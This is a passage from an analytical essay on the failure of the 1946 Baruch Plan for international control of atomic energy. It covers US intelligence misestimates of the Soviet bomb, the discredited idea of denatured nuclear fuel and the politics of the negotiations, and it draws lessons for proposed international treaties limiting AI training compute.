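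Unlike the NPT, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other countries accepted inspection, the 1947 proposals required the only nuclear power to disarm first. Goldschmidt concedes that Soviet leaders may have felt safe offering so much inspection because they were sure the West would refuse the condition attached to it. Even so, the proposals are the best evidence that the Soviet position had some substance. They spelled out inspectors' powers in enough detail for other governments to negotiate over them, which the Gromyko plan had not done.

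### Why Washington thought it had more time

General Groves expected the American monopoly to last about 20 years, according to War on the Rocks. President Truman reportedly thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, though he had said the opposite in public in October 1945. In 1948 Groves was still telling readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled people and scientists, in a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

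The Combined Development Trust was an American and British body that Groves used to bring the world's uranium under Western control. In December 1945 Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the countries in the Trust controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from producing countries. That figure covered existing mines, so it did not account for any uranium Soviet geologists might find once Stalin had ordered them to look.

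*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) is the fullest account of the intelligence failure. The analysts responsible worked in the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947. Their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
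| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days after the last of these forecasts. British intelligence had come somewhat closer, with a forecast of January 1951.

The June 1947 estimate was nearly right. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb about two years and seven months later. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts treated as the worst case. The Soviet reactor had actually started at Christmas 1946, and adding the same interval to that date gives August 1949, the month of the Soviet test.

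Analysts did not believe their own worst-case estimate, mainly because of uranium. The richest ore available to the West was at least 50 per cent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. Analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, which did not show the deposits in the Urals. Poor ore made the work slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

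By early 1947 the analysts had evidence that the figures were wrong. A chemical engineer at a factory near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to produce uranium metal from ore, and Steury knows of no other purpose for such a quantity. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate the Soviet Union would have used up its supposed reserves in less than four years, so the analysts decided that the programme could not be as large as the shipments implied, when they might have concluded that the reserves were larger.

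In July 1948 the CIA's director, Hillenkoetter (1948), informed Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that earlier figures for the reserves had been too low. He therefore raised the number of bombs he expected the Soviet Union to have by 1955, but he did not change the most probable date of the first one. An estimate from July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, mentions evidence of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. The analysts suggested that the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract.

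Some people outside the CIA made better estimates, including Bush and Conant in 1944. Goldschmidt recalls that most scientific experts expected a Soviet bomb to take between three and six years. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), summarising a book by the historian Michael Gordin, credits the US Air Force with the right answer. But Hillenkoetter's memo records that Air Force intelligence had agreed with his estimate of 1953, so opinion within the Air Force must have been divided.

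The effect of these forecasts on the talks is harder to establish. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes them as a crucial driver of policy during the American monopoly. An official who expected no Soviet bomb before 1953 could reasonably have thought that there was time for a plan with long stages and that holding out for good terms carried little risk. Goldschmidt remembers that Western delegates suspected the Soviet side of playing for time but had no idea how close it was to a test. A better forecast might have softened American terms, but it might equally have made officials more reluctant to give up their bombs.

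The CIA's mistakes support part of Henry Wallace's complaint about the order of the stages. The agency was wrong about both of the Soviet "cards" he had named, uranium and research. The ADA's early survey of raw materials would have revealed the deposits in the Urals while the United States still had its bombs.

### Did the window close in August 1949?

Some advocates of a pause in AI development say that diplomats haggled over the American plan until the Soviet test in 1949 made it too late to create an international authority. The test did matter. It ended the monopoly that the American plan had offered to give up, and the General Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work less than three months later.

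However, the political chance of an agreement had largely gone before the Soviet test. The UNAEC had reported an impasse fifteen months earlier, and Goldschmidt points to even earlier signs. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to develop its own nuclear weapons, after the Atomic Energy Act ended its wartime partnership with the Americans. In February the victors signed peace treaties with Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania that each included a promise not to have atomic weapons. Goldschmidt takes these clauses as proof that nobody still believed in a universal ban, which would have made them unnecessary.

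The missed-deadline version also suggests that there was a period before the rival began work when a deal would have been easy. The Soviet Union began work on the bomb before the Americans wrote their proposals. If there was such a period, it was during the war, when Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project.

Advocates of an early agreement on AI can accept all this and keep their main point, that bargaining becomes harder as a rival catches up. The American estimates strengthen that point, because they show that the United States did not know how much time it had left. Five days before the Soviet test, its analysts still thought the earliest possible date was most of a year away. A government that plans to negotiate just before a rival catches up in AI would need much better intelligence than the United States had in 1949. But the history does not support the assumption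 that the rival will wait for the outcome of the talks before it starts.

### "A similar proposal by Russia"

Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for an international treaty on AI, writes in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a Baruch Plan* that the American plan "was countered by a similar proposal by Russia". He adds that neither version could get past all five countries with a Security Council veto.

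The Soviet counterproposal of June 1946 provided for no international owner and no working system of inspection, and it put disarmament before control, the reverse of the American order. Both proposals had the stated aim of a world in which atomic energy served only peaceful purposes, and by the middle of 1947 both sides had accepted international inspectors, but calling the proposals similar leaves out nearly everything the governments argued about.

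The error affects Guerreschi's proposal for AI. He wants a group of states to open a constituent assembly, modelled on the convention that wrote the US constitution, so that no single country can veto the result at the start. If Washington and Moscow had wanted almost the same treaty, a better procedure might well have saved it, but they disagreed about who should own the plants and who should take the first risk. An assembly would have had to settle the same questions.

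His scheme would also allow the United States and China to join only together, so neither would be bound while the other stayed free. This part fits the history better, because it addresses the fear of going first that the American and Soviet governments both had in 1946. It would not settle what the United States and China must each reveal or shut down after joining, or in what order.

### A programme under way and the chance of a bargain

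The Soviet bomb programme does not by itself prove that the talks were a sham or that no offer could have succeeded. The United States was also making bombs during the talks, and a government that hopes for an agreement still has reason to keep working on a bomb in case the talks fail. If Stalin had stopped in 1946 and the negotiations had then collapsed, he would have had neither a treaty nor a bomb. Continuing the programme also gave him something to trade in the negotiations.

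Starting a weapons programme does not commit a country to finishing it. South Korea and Taiwan both started one and later gave it up under American pressure. Stalin's Soviet Union was far less exposed to such pressure, so their example does not show that Moscow would have done the same.

Gromyko's recollection concerns giving up the bomb, which is different from accepting limits on it. Goldschmidt also doubts that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948, and he thinks diplomats could hardly have finished a treaty before the Soviet test. But he wonders whether serious talks about the 1947 proposals might have led to a smaller bargain, in which two nuclear powers each kept a limited number of bombs and other countries had none. This is one participant's speculation about an approach nobody tried, and historians are mostly sceptical about how far Stalin would have gone.

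Writers who cite China's work on advanced AI as proof that it would never accept controls are likewise inferring a government's intentions from its programme. The Soviet case better supports the narrower claim that an agreement reached after a rival has begun must deal with the rival's existing laboratories, and that the rival's leaders will compare any offer with what they expect to build without an agreement.

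## The failed hope that nuclear fuel could be made useless for bombs

The Acheson–Lilienthal report would have let countries run some nuclear power stations of their own, on the grounds that the fuel could be "denatured". Denaturing meant mixing other isotopes into it so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. American scientists publicly qualified this claim less than two weeks after the report came out. The claim later proved wrong for plutonium and only partly right for uranium.

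### What denaturing was meant to do

Lilienthal's board wanted the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) to run only the dangerous activities. Power stations were hard to classify because they were among the most valuable peaceful uses of atomic energy but ran on the same uranium-235 or plutonium used in bombs.

A chemist could have removed an ordinary impurity from the fuel, but removing an isotope would have required a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge.

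Barnard and colleagues claimed that denatured fuel would work in a reactor "with no essential loss of effectiveness" and that nobody could make an effective explosive from it by any known method without first removing the added isotope.

The board hedged the second claim. It said a country could remove the denaturant, though this would take complex installations and considerable engineering skill. More ingenious methods might one day turn the fuel into a bomb without removing anything, a prospect the board called "dubious" before conceding soon afterwards that such developments "do not appear to be in principle impossible". It gave denaturing as a good example of why someone would have to keep reconsidering which activities were safe.

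### The rule for safe and dangerous reactors

The board judged a reactor by whether its fuel was denatured and by how much fuel it held compared with what a bomb needed.

| Amount of material | Denatured | Not denatured |
|---|---|---|
| Too little for a bomb | Safe | Probably safe with some supervision |
| Enough for a bomb | Probably safe with some supervision | Dangerous, so only the ADA may run it |

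A reactor that made large quantities of new bomb material was dangerous whatever fuel it used.

Small research reactors were the easy case because they would contain little fuel, all of it denatured. The board thought that even a country that combined the fuel from many of them would have no practical way to make a weapon.

Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts were "more marginal from the standpoint of safety", because they would contain much more fuel. To make weapons from it, a country would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the denaturant and build weapons plants. The board thought this might take two or three years and would be hard to miss.

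The board therefore proposed fairly light supervision. The ADA would approve each design and make sure that nobody could slip ordinary uranium or thorium into the reactor, where it would turn into new bomb material. ADA engineers would visit often, mainly to give technical advice, and the fuel lease would give them the right to enter. With these arrangements, the board expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

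### The scientists' statement of 9 April 1946

The State Department (1946) addressed denaturing again on 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, because people had been asking about it. General Groves, who had signed the letter recommending the report, had called together scientists who still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it. Twelve of them signed a short paper that the government could release without revealing secrets.

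The signatories included Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, and Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory that worked out how to make it. But the review was not independent, because Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas had helped write the report, and four others (Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher, Manson Benedict and Frank Spedding) had belonged to a technical committee that advised the board. Half the group therefore had some reason to defend the report, which makes their concessions more credible.

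They began by denying that the board had ever offered denaturing as a complete safeguard. This was fair, since the board had surrounded it with leases, design reviews and visits. They then gave three reasons for caution:

- **Time.** A country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it would need only some months.
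- **Strength.** In some cases denaturing would not rule out a weapon altogether, but would "reduce their effectiveness by a large factor".
- **Usefulness.** Denaturing would also affect different fuels differently in peaceful use, so nobody could estimate its value precisely without more experience of atomic power.

In their second point, the scientists retreated from the board's claim that no known method could make a bomb from denatured material unless someone first removed the denaturant. They now accepted that some denatured material might make a poor bomb with the denaturant still in it, though they did not say which material.

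The first point exposed a weakness in the board's reasoning. The scientists thought it unwise to rely on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed. The board expected denaturing to reduce the need for inspection, but denaturing would delay a cheat for long only if inspectors, or the ADA's control of raw materials, had already ruled out a hidden separation plant.

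If a country had taken the fuel from one of its licensed power reactors without any preparation, other governments might have had two or three years to respond. If it had secretly built a separation plant first, they might have had only months, even though the fuel was the same.

Despite these doubts, the twelve scientists thought denaturing would most probably "play a helpful part" in the board's scheme.

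The scientists' paper also suggests how the public had taken the original claim. They complained of "some public misunderstanding" about what denaturing was and how much safety it offered, and explained that secrecy had kept the technical facts out of print. They also restated two points that people had publicly challenged, that nobody could release atomic energy without uranium and that denaturing could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. Some commentators had evidently hoped that it could. Secrecy was probably part of the reason for the misunderstanding, but the board had also made a stronger claim in March than the twelve scientists were willing to make in April.

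### What the negotiators still assumed

Baruch kept denaturing in his plan but gave it less weight. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces, he proposed that the ADA lease denatured materials to countries for research reactors and, "to some extent", for power production. He added that these materials needed safeguards too, and that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. He did not mention that the board had encouraged the public to expect much from it.

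Baruch also adopted the board's view that the boundary between safe and dangerous work would move. The seventh of his fourteen measures called for constantly re-examining the boundary and for a way to revise it as conditions changed and scientists made new discoveries.

That autumn, the technical committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) found no scientific obstacle to control, but it was not endorsing denaturing. Control would have been technically possible even if denaturing did not work at all, because an international authority could in principle have run every reactor itself.

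### Why it failed for plutonium

Plutonium from a power reactor is normally a mixture of isotopes, some of which are undesirable in a bomb. Specialists call it "reactor-grade" to distinguish it from the purer "weapon-grade" plutonium that governments make for their arsenals. If denaturing had worked as the board hoped, a country could not have made an effective weapon from plutonium containing enough of the undesirable isotopes.

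In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The test is not quite conclusive, because the government has not published the plutonium's exact mixture of isotopes, and in 1962 "reactor-grade" included some plutonium that specialists would now put in an intermediate grade.

In a 1997 assessment, the US Department of Energy concluded that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes could be used in a nuclear weapon. A poor mixture makes a weapon harder to build, and governments with a choice have preferred weapon-grade plutonium, but reactor-grade plutonium is still not safe to distribute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats all plutonium as usable in weapons, except plutonium that consists very largely of the rare isotope plutonium-238.

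These later findings fit the twelve scientists' warning of April 1946 that denaturing would sometimes weaken a bomb without preventing it. They could have surprised someone who had read only the March report.

### Why it worked only partly for uranium

Denaturing was a better idea for uranium. Mixing in enough uranium-238 makes uranium-235 unsuitable for a bomb for as long as the two stay mixed. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low-enriched, and a country would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. Most nuclear power stations now run on fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. In this limited sense, much of the world adopted denatured uranium, though without calling it that or putting it under international ownership.

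Two problems remained. First, enrichment became much easier to hide. Barnard and colleagues thought separation plants would probably always be as huge and use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, but warned that this "is not a law of nature". Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need far less space and power. Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which the American, British and French leaders revealed in 2009. Also, if a country starts with reactor fuel, much of the enrichment needed for a bomb is already done.

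The second problem was that uranium-238, the obvious isotope for dilution, is also the one that turns into plutonium in a reactor. A country could therefore run a reactor on uranium that was useless for bombs, then extract plutonium from the used fuel.

### How much of the scheme depended on it

The board's case for letting countries run their own power reactors relied heavily on denaturing. Its case for international ownership did not.

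| Part of the scheme | Did it need denaturing? | Consequence if denaturing fails |
|---|---|---|
| National power reactors | Yes | The ADA runs them, or accepts a much greater risk |
| Light supervision of those reactors | Yes | Inspectors have to watch the fuel closely |
| Small research reactors | Partly | Each still has little fuel, but the ADA has to watch how much one country collects |
| ADA stockpiles | Partly | A country that seizes them can use them sooner |
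| ADA ownership of mines and production plants | No | The case for it stays the same, or grows stronger |
| Warning from a seizure or an unlicensed plant | No | The warning is just as clear, but leaves less time |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | No | None |

Under the board's own rule, a reactor with a large amount of fuel was safe only if the fuel was denatured. Once it became clear that denaturing did not work for plutonium, the ADA should therefore have taken over every national power reactor that ran on it. The ADA would then have run far more than the half of atomic power that the board expected. The board had wanted to avoid such centralisation, fearing that it might "make the price of security seem too high".

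The ADA might instead have let countries keep reactors that ran on low-enriched uranium and inspected them more heavily, roughly as the IAEA does today. But the inspectors would then have been looking for diverted plutonium at national reactors, an arrangement the board had rejected in the first section of its report.

Heavier inspection would also have been harder to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Denaturing was one of the few parts of the plan that eased this conflict, because it was expected to make reactors safe with fewer foreigners present.

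The warning system would still have worked, but less well. A seized plant or an unlicensed mine would still have raised the alarm. But the board had also wanted the ADA to denature its stocks where practicable, or keep them too dilute for bombs, so that anyone who seized them would take longer to make a weapon. For plutonium, that extra delay would have been shorter than the board hoped.

The other technical claim the scientists defended in April, that nuclear weapons require material from uranium or thorium, has held up better. Nobody has found a way to build one without such material, and even the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, needs it. The claim mattered more to the scheme than denaturing did, because the ADA's control began with the mines.

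The planners relied on a speculative technical fix in their plans for power stations, and their claim about known methods was too confident. But they also protected themselves against being wrong. The ADA would have owned the fuel and only leased it out. The national power reactors could not have started for several years, because the ADA's plants would first have had to make enough fuel for them, and the board welcomed the delay as a chance to study how to make them safe.

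The planners were weaker on what to do if the mistake came to light after the reactors were running, when a government might have had cities that depended on the electricity. They asked how the ADA could take a "safe" activity back from national control if new discoveries showed it to be dangerous. They said they were confident that someone could work out a method, but they did not propose one.

### Why the omission matters in writing on AI

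Writers on AI mostly give political reasons for the Baruch Plan's failure, and none of Hatz's four causes is technical. In their section on whether international control was viable, Zaidi and Dafoe discuss the problem of stages, the intrusiveness of monitoring, weak support in both countries, growing tension and confused policymaking, but not denaturing.

This is a reasonable account of the talks. Gromyko's main objections concerned the veto, national sovereignty and the order of disarmament, and the talks broke down long before anyone could have tried denatured fuel in a national power station. But readers can easily conclude that the scheme was technically sound and only needed governments to agree to it. If governments had signed the treaty, the ADA would sooner or later have had to tell them that some of the reactors it had promised them were too dangerous to keep.

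The omission affects the case for an international monopoly over advanced AI, which Emery-Xu and colleagues find attractive partly because it would need less intrusive monitoring than national programmes. Under the 1946 plan, a monopoly would have made illegal mines and plants easier to spot. But the plan's light supervision of national reactors depended on a separate assumption, that the ADA could supply fuel in a form that was hard to misuse. An AI monopoly that gave outside users access to powerful models would need a similar assumption about those models, and its designers would have to show that it was true.

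The failure of denaturing discredits only the part of the Acheson–Lilienthal report that left large reactors under national control. The board's main argument was that national control of bomb material was dangerous, and that argument is stronger if countries can't make the material harmless. A critic of international control who argued that the failure discredits the whole report would be making the opposite mistake.

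### A draft AI agreement that can move its own line

An agreement to limit AI also has to separate safe work from dangerous work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty that uses numbers to separate the two. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people at everything would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this.

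The draft divides new AI systems by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train them:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

Like the 1946 rule about fuel, these limits restrict something inspectors can measure rather than the danger itself. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. The draft, like the 1946 scheme, also treats the act as the offence, whatever the motive. The coalition assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

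Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limits could go out of date quickly. They cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a system that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would need fewer than 10²² a little over four years later, and its makers would not have to report it. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods as well as large training runs.

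Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If another invention did the same, a system that previously needed just enough computing to be banned would need only about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which inspectors could approve.

The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body lower the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The new limit would last thirty days and then need approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The same emergency procedure applies to the size of computer cluster that inspectors must monitor and to the boundaries of banned research. The technical body could also loosen the rules, for example by allowing larger training runs for medical technology or self-driving cars,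 unless a council member objected.

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides the means of revision that the Acheson–Lilienthal report called for, and specifies who decides, how fast and for how long. The 1946 board said that the charter would need a way to redefine activities as safe or dangerous, but left open whether changes should go to individual governments, to a UN body such as the Security Council, or only to the ADA's own management.

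Their answer gives each council member a veto. If the new method mostly helped Chinese companies, China could let the lower limit lapse after thirty days, and the United States could do the same if the method helped American ones. The procedure works well for securing a month of discussion, but keeping the lower limit would depend on both governments still wanting the treaty to work.

The technical body would also have to notice that the line had moved. Scher and colleagues expect it to learn partly from the medium-sized training runs it monitors. The 1946 board would probably have wanted it to do its own research too, as the ADA was meant to. For AI, such research has an obvious drawback, because it could produce the better methods that the treaty is designed to stop.

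A lower limit would also do little about systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025. Developers have released many of them openly, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them and restricts only large amounts of further training. The ADA would have had more control over its power reactors, because they would have needed new fuel from time to time and it could have refused to supply it. A copied AI model needs nothing more from its developer, although running the largest ones takes enough chips that inspectors under the draft might notice.

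## Would different terms have won agreement?

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and AI, concludes that "a few small changes to history" could have spared the world a lot of existential risk. The American terms are the obvious thing to change, since Baruch chose some of them himself and several of his colleagues thought them unwise. The argument that a better offer would have worked has four premises:

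1. The terms that Baruch added caused the Soviet refusal.
2. Without them, Stalin would have accepted foreign ownership and inspection of Soviet atomic plants.
3. The American government would have made the softer offer, and the Senate would have ratified the treaty.
4. The agreement would then have held.

The argument needs all four premises, and showing that Baruch chose his terms badly supports only the first.

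### Baruch's terms and the Soviet refusal

Gromyko gave the first premise some support when he singled out the veto clause and asked the delegates to remove it. Baruch could not easily have agreed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he had left himself little room to compromise by overselling the clause to the American public and politicians. But Baruch did not get his way on general disarmament. He had wanted the plan to cover it, and leaving it out allowed the Soviet Union to announce the idea as part of its own proposal.

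Most of the Soviet objections would have remained without Baruch's additions on punishment and the veto. Gromyko also rejected international ownership and wanted a ban on the bomb before any control, and on both points he disagreed with the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Soviets continued to raise the same objections after Baruch resigned. According to a draft directive to the Soviet delegation from November 1948, which the Wilson Center published from Stalin's papers, a proposed system of quotas for atomic production would be of no use unless governments first prohibited atomic weapons.

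The majority in the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) never dropped the demand about the veto, so nobody found out how Moscow would have answered the same plan without that demand. Baruch's terms were probably one cause of the refusal, but there is little evidence that they were decisive.

### What Stalin might have accepted

The best evidence for the second premise is the change in the Soviet position on inspection. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international control, and in June 1947 his government offered inspectors regular access to atomic plants. Moscow did both while its bomb programme was well under way, so the programme did not stop it from making some concessions.

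However, this evidence concerns inspection. The second premise also requires that Stalin would have accepted international ownership, and no Soviet proposal came close to that. Critics of Baruch usually have in mind a softer offer, the Acheson–Lilienthal report as written, but international ownership was the report's central idea. An offer without it might have had a better chance in Moscow, but Lilienthal's board had thought such an offer unsafe.

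Historians mostly doubt that Stalin would have agreed to any form of control. Zaidi and Dafoe rely on several studies, above all *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko. On this reading, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the Americans or offset their bombs by other means, such as larger conventional forces. He took "scientific exchange" to mean extracting what he could from the United States, and he opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, an enormous commitment for a country devastated by the war.

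The claim about foreign missions is hard to reconcile with the inspection proposals of 1947, unless Stalin was counting on the West to refuse them. Goldschmidt allowed for that possibility, but the documents are not conclusive.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that would have remained even if Stalin had been more willing. They take it from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call it a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need to see enough to catch a country cheating, but what they see, such as the locations of important factories, also helps an enemy plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow the access that the other needs to detect cheating.

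In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart on inspection, because the United States feared secret atomic plants and the Soviet Union relied on secrecy for its protection. Softer terms on punishment would not have changed either position. Earlier American disarmament would have made it safer for Moscow to admit inspectors, but Washington would then have needed more access, because it would have had no bombs to fall back on if inspectors missed a hidden plant.

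Stalin's attitude was not necessarily fixed. Zubok suggests that American conduct before the talks may have hardened it, for example when Truman cancelled lend-lease, the wartime aid programme. If so, changes to American policy in 1945 would have improved the chances of agreement more than changes to the wording of an atomic treaty.

### A softer offer had already failed in Washington

The American government had tried softer terms six months before Baruch's speech. The plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 had looser stages than Bush had proposed, and the version he presented left out key passages on stages. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the omission upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. Byrnes had also kept powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his policymaking, and they felt slighted and undermined his efforts.

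An earlier proposal also failed. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed a simple covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Stimson said nothing about safeguards. Some of those who discussed his memorandum thought he wanted to give the bomb to the Soviets.

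These episodes help explain why Truman chose Baruch. He wanted someone acceptable to Congress and to conservative opinion, though he soon regretted the choice. Zaidi and Dafoe think a representative who knew more about the subject and was more interested in it might have been better for international control. But that person would have had less credibility with the senators whose votes a treaty needed, and a concession that pleased Moscow was likely to lose support in Washington.

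The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which meant 64 votes if all 96 senators voted. The Senate had shown it could support a new kind of international body when it approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, but the Charter gave the United States a veto and did not require it to give up any factories. In November 1946 the Republicans, who were less favourable to international control than the Democrats, won control of the Senate with 51 seats. An atomic treaty in 1947 would have needed 19 Republican votes even if all 45 Democrats had supported it.

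### The Atomic Energy Act and the scientists

Congress was also arguing about who should run atomic energy at home. An army-backed bill appeared in October 1945, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. The fight lasted until Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. Liberals generally wanted civilians in charge, while Republicans and conservatives favoured a strong role for the military. The military opposed both civilian and international control.

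Zaidi and Dafoe think the domestic and international debates harmed each other by running at the same time. Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it on international control too. The scientists had limited time for lobbying. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom they quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into winning civilian control than into examining their government's international plans. The domestic bills also divided the scientists. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the army's bill, which most younger and less prominent atomic scientists opposed.

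After news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, public opinion moved towards the military, and Truman moved with it. The Act's ban on sharing industrial information would have made it hard to offer Moscow an early disclosure as a sign of good faith.

The Act was a smaller obstacle to a finished treaty. Under Section 8, any part of the Act that conflicted with a later treaty approved by the Senate would have no further effect. A Senate vote for the treaty would therefore also have overridden the conflicting secrecy rules, but the required two-thirds majority would have been hard to get.

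### The military and the Bikini tests

Some officials relied on the bomb to protect Western Europe and also valued it as a source of diplomatic pressure. In January 1946, General Groves told Congress that there had to be either a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. He did not expect governments to find a way to enforce an end to war, and unless they did, he wanted the United States to keep the bomb.

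Many of the people defending the arsenal did not know how small it was. A January 1946 plan by a committee of the Joint Chiefs assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Curtis LeMay, a senior air force officer, complained that secrecy made it hard to plan how to deliver them. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the figure in 1947. Better information might have made some officials more willing to trade the bombs away, but it could just as easily have persuaded them to build more first.

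In July 1946 a joint task force of the American army and navy exploded two atomic bombs near a fleet of unwanted warships at Bikini Atoll. The first explosion came seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as a product of rivalry between the services, each of which wanted a larger part in atomic war. The timing did not help the American offer look sincere. But the tests do not explain the initial Soviet refusal well, because Gromyko made his counterproposal on 19 June, before the first explosion, and the Soviet Union had by then been pursuing its bomb programme urgently for almost a year. At most, one can say that Soviet leaders knew the tests were coming and had no reason to find them reassuring.

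Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, might not have removed these obstacles had he lived, though some people think a different president could have. Zaidi and Dafoe think he would probably have handled atomic policy differently from Truman, but they also report Craig and Radchenko's view that Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been by the end of his life. Roosevelt also heard Bohr's appeal for international control in 1944 and came away mainly thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

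### Was the American offer only propaganda?

Asking whether better terms would have secured an agreement makes little sense if Washington never wanted one. Historians disagree about whether it did, partly because the people involved wanted different things and some of them changed their minds.

Zaidi and Dafoe, citing Bernstein and Herken, find every indication that the Acheson–Lilienthal report's drafters believed their plan could work. Byrnes had a more bureaucratic reason for setting up the committee. He wanted to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let the proposal go ahead, though nobody is sure how committed he was. By midyear he had decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy.

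Baruch's sincerity is the hardest to defend, since historians now think he was at best weakly committed to international control. He and his associates believed their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a softer one because, without a deal, they expected their country to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Others in Washington saw political advantages in the talks themselves. Negotiating would answer public worries about the bomb, and the Soviet Union could be blamed if the talks failed.

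On 20 November 1946 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Dekanozov, reported to Stalin on a conversation with the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith. According to the Wilson Center, Smith indicated that Truman was interested in the control of atomic energy, and he wanted to meet Stalin when the Soviet leader returned from Sochi. Ambassadors often say such things out of politeness, so this is weak evidence. But a private approach would be odd if the American campaign was purely for show, because it had no audience to impress.

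"Only propaganda" therefore goes too far for the spring of 1946 but is much closer to the truth by the autumn. It also settles less than it seems to, because a government that expects a refusal can still find it very awkward to withdraw its offer if the other side accepts. Stalin could have tested American sincerity by agreeing to the plan in principle and bargaining over the details. He did something like this with the American resolution on general disarmament that December.

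The doubts about sincerity are a stronger objection to the third premise. Truman would have lost support at home by softening the terms, and he had no reason to accept that loss if he expected Moscow to refuse anyway.

Signore Galilei concludes from the episode that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still achieve nothing. That may well be true of some negotiations. The description of the people and their good faith fits Lilienthal's board, but the board did not take part in the negotiations, and by the time the talks were properly under way, neither government seems to have expected them to succeed.

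### Would a treaty have lasted?

There are some reasons to think a treaty could have lasted. Once international staff were running the mines and reactors in the United States and the Soviet Union, any attempt by either country to take them back would have been obvious. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived for more than half a century, through several periods of hostility between its most powerful members.

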